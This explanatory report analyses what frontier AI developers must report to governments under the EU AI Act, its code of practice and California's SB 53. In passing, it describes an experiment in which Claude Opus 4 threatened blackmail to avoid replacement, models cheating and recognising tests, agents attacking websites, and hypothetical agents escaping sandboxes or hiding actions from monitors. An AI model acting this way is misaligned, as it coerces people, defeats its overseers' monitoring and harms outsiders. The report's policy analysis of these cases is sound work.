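# What frontier AI developers must tell governments about safety

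## Safety findings and the kinds of duty to report them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test their models for dangerous abilities, internally assess the risks of using them, and occasionally have accidents with them. Anything a developer learns in these ways about the danger of its model is a *safety finding*. The European Union, California, New York, Illinois, South Korea and China have passed laws that require developers to report some safety findings to an authority (New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027). Developers share the rest by choice or keep them to themselves.

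### Frontier models and computing thresholds

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strengths, called weights. In training, an algorithm feeds the network text, images and other data and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Developers don't program the model's abilities directly, so they have to test it to learn what it can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of such developers small.

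The word "frontier" has no agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes after comparing several. The safety commitments that 16 companies signed at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also includes models no more than a year behind the best. Under either definition, a model can stop counting as frontier without changing, because rival models improve. This makes either definition awkward to use in a statute, since a company has to know in advance whether the law applies to it.

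Legislators have mostly resorted to setting thresholds by computing power, measured as the number of operations performed over the whole of training. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, and its count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the law firm Orrick's guide *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would reach 10^25 in about twelve days and 10^26 in just under four months.

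Compute thresholds are attractive mainly because training compute is relatively easy to measure, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes, and a company can estimate it before training starts. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, so compute is a rough proxy for the ability to do harm. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes such thresholds as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", which seems fair. They identify models that need a closer look, but only testing can then establish whether a given model is dangerous.

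The compute threshold in a law greatly affects how many models it covers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that in April 2025 about 30 public models were above 10^25 operations and two were above 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81. In its analysis of SB 53, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave four examples of modern frontier models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. If only two public models had passed 10^26 that spring, those four could not all have met the bill's definition, which uses the 10^26 threshold.

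The proxy is also getting weaker. Developers now improve results by giving a model more computing time to answer a question, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of the existing thresholds, found none that imposes a duty based on that computing. It also lists ways to reach frontier ability while staying below the thresholds, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. How much this matters depends on how many developers are near a threshold, which is hard for outsiders to know.

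### How developers test for danger

Dangerous-capability tests measure how much harm a person could do with a model's help, mainly with biological or chemical weapons or in cyberattacks. The most direct method is an uplift trial. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Mythos Preview. One group worked on a virology protocol with a version of the model that lacked the usual safeguards, while the comparison groups had either Claude Opus 4.6 or no model. The uplift is the difference in performance between the groups.

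Other tests measure how well the safeguards hold when someone tries to trick the model into helping. Outside companies can run these too, once they have access. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on new releases, reported on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. It gives a 5.7 percent chance that a single attempt will break the model's chemical-weapons safeguards.

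Loss of control is harder to test. Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Developers can't stage that safely, so they look for precursors instead. They measure how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks (8 percent of runs for Gemini 4 Neon, according to Gray Swan) and build "honeypots", situations in which the model has a chance to misbehave and no obvious sign that anyone is watching. The California committee describes an experiment roughly like this on Claude Opus 4. Researchers let the model learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail him to prevent the replacement.

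Such results are hard to interpret. The blackmail happened in a contrived scenario, and the committee notes that experts disagree considerably about how much risk such behavior implies. Good results are also doubtful because, according to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Developers are often left with a judgment rather than a fact. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records OpenAI's April 2025 statement that several biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A duty to report a judgment like this is much harder for a legislature to draft than a duty to report a death.

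### Why the developer usually knows first

Developers use their best models internally before they release them, if they release them at all. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. During this period, staff can see test results, logs and any misbehavior, and they may be working with versions that lack the public safeguards.

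A government can't see a purely internal system as well as its developer can. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that users, researchers, journalists and competitors all generate information about a released product, whether the company likes it or not, but none about a purely internal system. The paper describes the result as circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep details of a model's abilities private, since rivals would want them.

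Outsiders sometimes get access to a model before the public does. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed before the public launch on 9 July. The developer still had access first, but its advantage over outsiders shrinks further after release. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The developer may never notice harm that is spread thinly over many users.

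### Four kinds of duty

Laws use four main devices to get safety findings out of companies, and a single law may combine several.

The most familiar kind is the **event report**, which a company must file when something happens. What it must report depends mostly on the trigger, the fact that must exist before the duty arises. The EU AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", which Sidhu and colleagues read as covering harm that has already occurred. California's term, "critical safety incident", also covers one form of deception by a model, even if it hurt no one. Neither definition covers near misses in general, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Mature high-risk industries collect reports of near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

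A **scheduled filing** is due at regular intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong, so it can include findings that an event report would miss. In California and New York, companies file a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But Delaney and colleagues say that developers keep significant discretion over the contents, and Kwon and Casper object that a summary does not include the underlying test data.

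A company may also have a **duty to answer** when a regulator asks for information. Such requests can go much deeper than a summary. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let regulators request code, data and model weights. The weakness is that regulators have to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper note that officials using the bill's powers would already need to know which companies to investigate.

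The **ban on false statements** applies only when a company speaks, so on its own it can be satisfied by staying silent. SB 53, for instance, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage), with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban is more effective alongside a filing duty, because the company must then write something that isn't misleading.

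A hypothetical case shows how much these duties differ. A developer submits its quarterly summary on 1 April. On 10 April it finishes an uplift trial on an unreleased model. People without training did far better on a dangerous laboratory protocol with the model than without it. The trial harms nobody, and the company keeps the model for internal use.

A duty to report harmful events does not require the company to report the result, because no harm has occurred. Under the filing duty, the result belongs in the next summary, on 1 July, nearly twelve weeks later, and perhaps in a single sentence. The company must provide the result on 11 April only if a regulator with the power to demand test results asks for it then. The ban on false statements stops the company from announcing that its tests found no such ability, but it allows the company to say nothing. The developer can therefore comply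 with all four duties while the government remains unaware of the result all spring. Without the scheduled filing, the government may never learn of it. The result would then be a *candor gap*, a safety finding that a government would want to know about and that the developer has no legal duty to report.

### Telling the public and telling a government

A law can require a developer to publish a finding, report it to an authority, or both. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between public documents, such as system cards, and private periodic reports to regulators. A system card describes a model and its tests, and the developer usually publishes it when the model is released. In 2025, Google reported in the equivalent document for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed an early-warning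 threshold for assistance with cyberattacks. Officials could read this along with everyone else. However, a document published at release comes too late for a danger that arises during internal use. Where the law requires publication, it may also let the developer remove trade secrets and security details.

A confidential report can contain more than a public one. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies describe their defenses against malicious employees only in a confidential annex, because publishing the description would help those employees. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that commercially sensitive details of training go only to government, while findings about risks and safeguards also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports. But confidentiality means that fewer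 people can spot a mistake. California exempts the summaries on internal use from its public records law, so if the office that receives them overlooks an important sentence, there may be nobody else to notice it.

### Five questions for every regime

Reporting laws differ a great deal in wording, and the quickest way to compare them is to put the same five questions to each.

Who has a duty to report depends partly on the computing threshold. In the US state laws, some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

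Possible triggers for a duty to report include a death, a model's release, a regulator's letter or a set date. A legislature could also make a test result a trigger.

A reporting deadline depends on when the count starts as well as how many days it allows. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, counted from the day they discover the incident. A company that takes two months to work out what happened may therefore meet the deadline even if it reports well over two months after the event.

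Reports of safety findings may go to an emergency office, a specialist AI regulator or the police, which differ in what they can do with them. According to Kolt and colleagues, a government recipient needs secure handling of information, the technical competence to understand it, the authority and resources to act, and independence.

Under SB 53, a developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The legislature cut the maximum from $10 million during the bill's passage. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

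## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, was one of the first laws to require reports of AI safety incidents. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted such a requirement for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The Act calls a developer a "provider" if it places a model on the EU market under its own name, even if the model is free. Providers of general-purpose models answer to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and in practice to its AI Office. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

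### Notification and documentation

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10^25 training operations or the provider knows that it will. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission says it expects providers to estimate the total before they start a large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. The Commission can therefore learn that a model exists months before anyone outside the company can use it. It learns little else at that point. Article 52 requires the information that shows the model meets the threshold, which is mostly a computing estimate, and there may not yet be a finished model to test.

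The provider can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The extra duties for systemic-risk models apply unless and until the Commission agrees. Good safeguards generally don't help the provider's case, because the Commission looks at the risk the model would present without them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

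The Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells each version under a new name. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027, so a product launched in late 2026 may still be exempt until then if it comes from the same run as one of those models. The Commission concedes in its answers that telling whether a release is a new model may require non-public details of the training process.

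Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations. For systemic-risk models, the documentation must also describe the evaluation methods and any adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The provider must give the documentation to the AI Office on request, but Article 53 doesn't require it to disclose even a worrying test result until the Office asks.

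### Article 55 and the definition of a serious incident

Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, protect it and its hardware against cyberattack, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among the risks they must address.

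Incident reporting is the only one of these duties that requires a company to contact the government unprompted. Article 55 requires a provider to run dangerous-capability tests but not to send in the results.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these harms:

- "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health";
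- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure";
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights";
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

The word "indirectly" makes this fairly broad. A chatbot's bad advice could qualify if someone follows it and dies. Many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, and industry has complained about this. For example, the Act puts no figure on "serious harm to property", whereas the US state laws set a dollar amount. The definition also refers to an AI *system*, while Article 55 applies to providers of *models*. A system is a model plus other components, such as an interface. The Commission says that AI agents, which act on their surroundings as well as producing text, typically count as systems, so the mismatch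 probably matters little for them.

In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on what a serious incident is, but only for the duty that applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that police forces or employers use. The European Commission (2025) states that the draft does not deal with the separate duty in Article 55. Providers of frontier models can use the draft's reasoning as a guide, but they can't rely on it.

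### The code of practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* specifies how many days developers have to report an incident and what the report must contain, neither of which is in Article 55. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models and covers much more than incident reporting.

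A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, its general policy for deciding which risks it will accept. The framework divides risk into tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards for each tier. In it, the company also estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far, which helps governments plan ahead. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

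The **model report** covers a single model and should reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. It describes the model's abilities and tendencies, the risks the company identified, the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards. It must also explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would invalidate that justification. The company must update the report if it has reason to think the justification no longer holds. It generally must also update the reports for its most capable models on the market every six months.

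This is the strongest part of the European regime for test results. If the hypothetical developer with the alarming uplift trial has signed the code and wants to sell the model in Europe, the result belongs in the model report, and the AI Office gets it without having to ask. If the company keeps the model to itself for several months, the Office may not get the result before release, because the timing of the report depends on when the model goes on the market.

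Signatories must also let qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company looked for evaluators and couldn't find any. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in November 2026 that the AI Act requires the use of external experts. But Article 55 of the Act requires adversarial testing without specifying who does it, and the firm commitment to outside evaluators is in the code.

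#### Incident deadlines

The code sets the deadline for a first report by the type of harm.

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of a model's weights, by a thief or by the model itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
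| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Three of these deadlines match those in Article 73 of the Act for high-risk systems. The code adds the five-day deadline, and Article 3(49) does not list a cybersecurity breach among its harms.

The time limit for the initial report starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

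If a power grid fails on 1 March and the provider discovers on 20 April that its model was involved, its first report is due on 22 April, 52 days after the failure. If it files that day, an update is due by 20 May. If it resolves the incident on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July. The provider could meet every deadline and still leave the AI Office uninformed for seven weeks, but only if it was honestly unaware of its model's role for most of that time.

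Under the code of practice, companies must look for incidents beyond their own logs. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists media reports, research papers and incident databases among the sources companies must monitor. They must also give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents.

#### The reporting template

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the template's fields follow the code, and companies can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. A company must provide the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and its response so far. It adds a root-cause analysis as it works out what happened.

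The template also has a place for patterns that the company noticed while monitoring the model, including data on near misses. This is the only place where the European system collects this data, and it does so only when the near misses appear to be connected to a serious incident.

The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which a notification doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The doubt seems reasonable, since the department that receives the reports also enforces the Act.

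#### Signatories and everyone else

Arab48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers model reports and incidents. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign because it said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

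A company that hasn't signed the code still has every duty in Article 55 and must show the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) suggests that such a company compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about these companies. The Commission has to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which gives signatories a small advantage.

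Signing the code mainly makes a developer's reporting duties more specific. A non-signatory must report a serious incident "without undue delay", but it could argue that a three-week delay was not undue. It has no specific duty to file a model report before release, though it would have to convince the Commission that whatever it does instead is adequate.

### Powers and fines

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets them out article by article.

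Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint experts, and the provider has to give access. Article 93 lets it order a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. Before such an order, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider, who can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

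Fines under Article 101 can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million. A provider with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

The Commission can fine a provider for failing to report a serious incident, refusing access to a model, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The word "incomplete" is important because the Commission can therefore fine a provider for leaving out the awkward part of an answer.

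The Commission has fairly few people to use these powers. Just before the powers took effect, The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had 36 staff. The AI Office had said it would continue to rely mainly on informal compliance dialogues and use formal powers where the dialogues proved insufficient, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

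The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and he probably knows, since his firm, where he is a partner, represents providers before the Office. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, gives 29 August.

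One set of questions covered safety and security, including external evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other covered copyright and training data and, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries nor taken part in informal talks. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

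It is less clear who received the safety questions. Cornelißen notes that in September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received a formal request. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that by November Virkkunen was saying the Commission had written to all the main AI companies and all had replied.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, when the Office supervises AI *systems*, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for answering incorrectly. Article 101 looks stricter for providers of *models*, since it allows a fine for failing to comply with a request.

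#### The incident reports

Meanwhile, the reporting duty was first being used in practice. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another incident involved DseWiki, a German website for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used the site as a message board. They stored results, exchanged links and answers, and in some cases tried to exploit the site's security flaws. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) relays the findings of four researchers, who counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents.

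On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warning that such reports are "not just a tick-box", but he would not say when this one had arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the deadline. Cornelißen cites reporting that the company's leadership knew about the incident weeks before OpenAI confirmed it publicly on 5 September. OpenAI may or may not have told the Commission in those weeks.

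A few days later, researchers published an account of another attack by OpenAI agents, this one in May on RubyGems, a library of code packages for the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had filed no formal report about this attack, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when Regnier said that it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the news channel Euronews reported in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.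 That report may overstate how formal the process was. When reporters asked three weeks later what might come next, Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that opening investigations was "also possible".

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

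Virkkunen explained that the Commission had received incident reports but didn't have the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She suggested that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. That is plausible, but companies may also have known of incidents and concluded that they had no duty to report them. The public record doesn't show which explanation applies to which incident. Either way, the Commission has to ask how many incidents occurred because it isn't getting that number through mandatory reports.

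Several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have since urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. In their letter, which Uuk summarizes, they also ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about their computing power and test results. The second request seems more important to me as long as 36 people have to work mostly from the companies' own documents.

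### Models that are not yet on the market

Several of the 2026 incidents happened during internal testing, and whether the Act covers a model at that stage is a surprisingly hard question.

A company that has not yet placed a model on the market could argue that the Act's text gives it no duties. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before market placement, and Article 2(8) excludes such activity from the Act's scope, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. The Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market.

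The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Virkkunen says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, which begins, under the Commission's guidelines, with the large pre-training run. The Act's text gives this reading good support. The duty to notify can arise before training is complete, which would be strange if the Act did not apply until release. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its use. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, provides for a report if a model's "development or use" causes a serious incident. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they can't override its articles.

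Internal use can also count as placing a model on the market. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, it does "at least" where the use is essential for a product or service offered to others in the EU, or where it affects the rights of people there. Ordinary models have an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that it doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. The argument for covering internal use is strongest when that use is inside the EU, because the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the Union", but most frontier developers test their models in the United States.

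The rule that all versions from one pre-training run count as one model may matter more in practice than any of this. If a company sells one version in Europe, an unreleased version from the same run is legally the same model, and the company is already its provider. The company would then have to report an incident with the unreleased version if it caused one of the listed harms. The case for coverage is weakest for a model from a new run that a company uses only in its American offices. The Commission would probably say the Act covers that model too, but Constantin reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach, and a company facing a large fine would have a serious argument in court.

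### Incidents without a listed harm

On its face, Article 3(49) covers only incidents that have already led to a death, a disruption, an infringement or damage. A company may report when it only suspects that its model was the cause, but the harm itself must have occurred. The definition excludes dangerous test results, near misses and the harmless deception that California makes reportable.

The code's five-day category might soften this for signatories. A cyberattack, or a model copying its own weights to an outside server, would seem to qualify as a "serious cybersecurity breach" whatever happens afterwards. But the deadlines apply to serious incidents, and the Act's definition of those doesn't mention cybersecurity. The category could be an extra kind of reportable event, or a shorter deadline for breaches that also cause a listed harm. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, said after the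 code appeared that it left open the criteria for reporting a serious incident.

OpenAI's conduct in September fits either reading. It reported the wiki incident, though *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that the Act may not have required this. It had not reported the RubyGems attack, which looks at least as serious. Euractiv presented that omission as a breach of the rules but acknowledged that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

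Virkkunen told the reporters in Lisbon that companies always have to report any incident to the Commission. Her statement helps show what the Commission wants, but it is too broad as a description of the Act, since Article 55 covers only serious incidents and Article 3(49) restricts those to four harms. The Commission could partly settle the matter by issuing guidance on Article 55, like its draft for high-risk systems, though guidance can't add a harm that the legislature left out.

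*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. For example, an agent could break out of its test environment and find a way into a hospital's network, but be shut down before it gets in because an engineer happens to notice. The agent would have harmed nobody and damaged nothing, so the company could argue that it owes the AI Office no report. If the agent had gone on to disrupt the hospital seriously and irreversibly, a signatory to the code of practice would have had two days to report it.

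## California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53, might require a report about the agent that almost got into the hospital's network, but only if the agent deceived its developer along the way. In most other respects, the law requires less than the European rules do.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), that bill would have required outside safety audits, a "kill switch" and clearer legal liability for harm, and SB 53 was the compromise. Legislators then narrowed SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They dropped independent audits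 that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, so some duties can apply before the model is finished. Several duties apply only to large developers, a category based on revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of affiliated companies.

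| Duty | Who has it |
| --- | --- |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer |
| Publish basic facts about a model when deploying it | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results when deploying a model | Large developers |
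| Send the state summaries of risk assessments from internal use | Large developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework | Large developers |

The Act's penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller company must by law report an incident, but it faces no civil penalty under the Act if it fails to.

### Critical safety incidents

The Act defines a *critical safety incident* as any of these four events:

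- **Interference with weights.** Someone gets unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results.
- **Loss of control.** Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception of the developer.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

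Except for deception, an incident must cause harm before a developer has to report it. For example, if a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights, SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft until it results in an injury or a catastrophe.

Property damage counts only as catastrophic harm, and only if a single incident causes more than $1 billion of it. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count. The model must also have done one of three things: provided expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful federal government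 activity.

If an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $400 million worth of a bank's records without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report it on the most natural reading of SB 53. California could argue that a catastrophic risk had partly materialized, since the loss could easily have been larger. But the developer could answer that a risk of losing over $1 billion has not materialized when the loss is $400 million.

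The part of SB 53 that protects employees defines a critical safety incident more broadly. There, interference with model weights also counts if it damages property, and the definition covers models below the computing threshold. This broader definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not affect what the company must report.

CalMatters writes that the law "sets a high bar" for reportable incidents, but its article mentions only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialized. The article omits the deception category, which is the most unusual part of the law's definition and the hardest to apply.

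#### When deception is reportable

The deception must be aimed at the developer. A model that tricks a customer or an outside website doesn't meet the definition, however much damage it does. A model that ignores an instruction or breaks out of its test environment without hiding it apparently doesn't meet the definition either.

The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception. If a model lies in a honeypot built to see whether it would lie, the developer doesn't have to report it. But if the model hides its actions from the monitoring system during a test of its chemistry knowledge, the exception shouldn't apply. Developers run many tests like the chemistry one, so they could find a reportable incident well before they release a model.

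The final condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", gives developers the most discretion. The Act doesn't define the baseline for the increase or how to measure it. For example, an agent might delete a line from a log to hide that it skipped a tedious task. This subverts monitoring, but a company could fairly conclude that it doesn't make the death of 50 people any more likely. Without some condition like this, the state might receive thousands of reports about trivial cheating. But the condition also lets the developer make the first judgment about how alarming its own model is, and nobody else learns of the event if the developer decides it didn't materially increase the risk.

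In the Act's opening findings, the Legislature states that incident reports help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But a new capability is not a critical safety incident under the Act. If a developer discovered that its model could design a novel pathogen, none of the four categories of incident would apply.

### Reporting deadlines

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the governor's disaster-response agency, within 15 days of discovering it. The date of discovery is fairly easy to establish when someone has died, but harder when a model has been deceptive, because it can take weeks to work out what the model was doing. If a monitor flags a strange log entry on 3 March and engineers conclude on 20 April that the model was hiding something, the report could be due on 18 March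 or 5 May, depending on which event counts as discovery. The EU code's standard of reasonable suspicion avoids some of this uncertainty.

The deadline drops to 24 hours when a developer learns that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police or another public safety agency. This rule applies only if a critical safety incident has already occurred. For example, a company might read its logs and find a user who is about to release a nerve agent that its model helped him make. If nobody has been hurt yet and the model deceived no one, there is no critical safety incident. The company would surely call the police anyway, but SB 53 would not require it to.

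The Act also leaves it slightly unclear whether the 24-hour notice replaces the 15-day report. It makes the longer deadline "subject to" the shorter one, and the summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presents the two as alternatives. A cautious company would make both reports, since an emergency call to a local police force might never reach OES.

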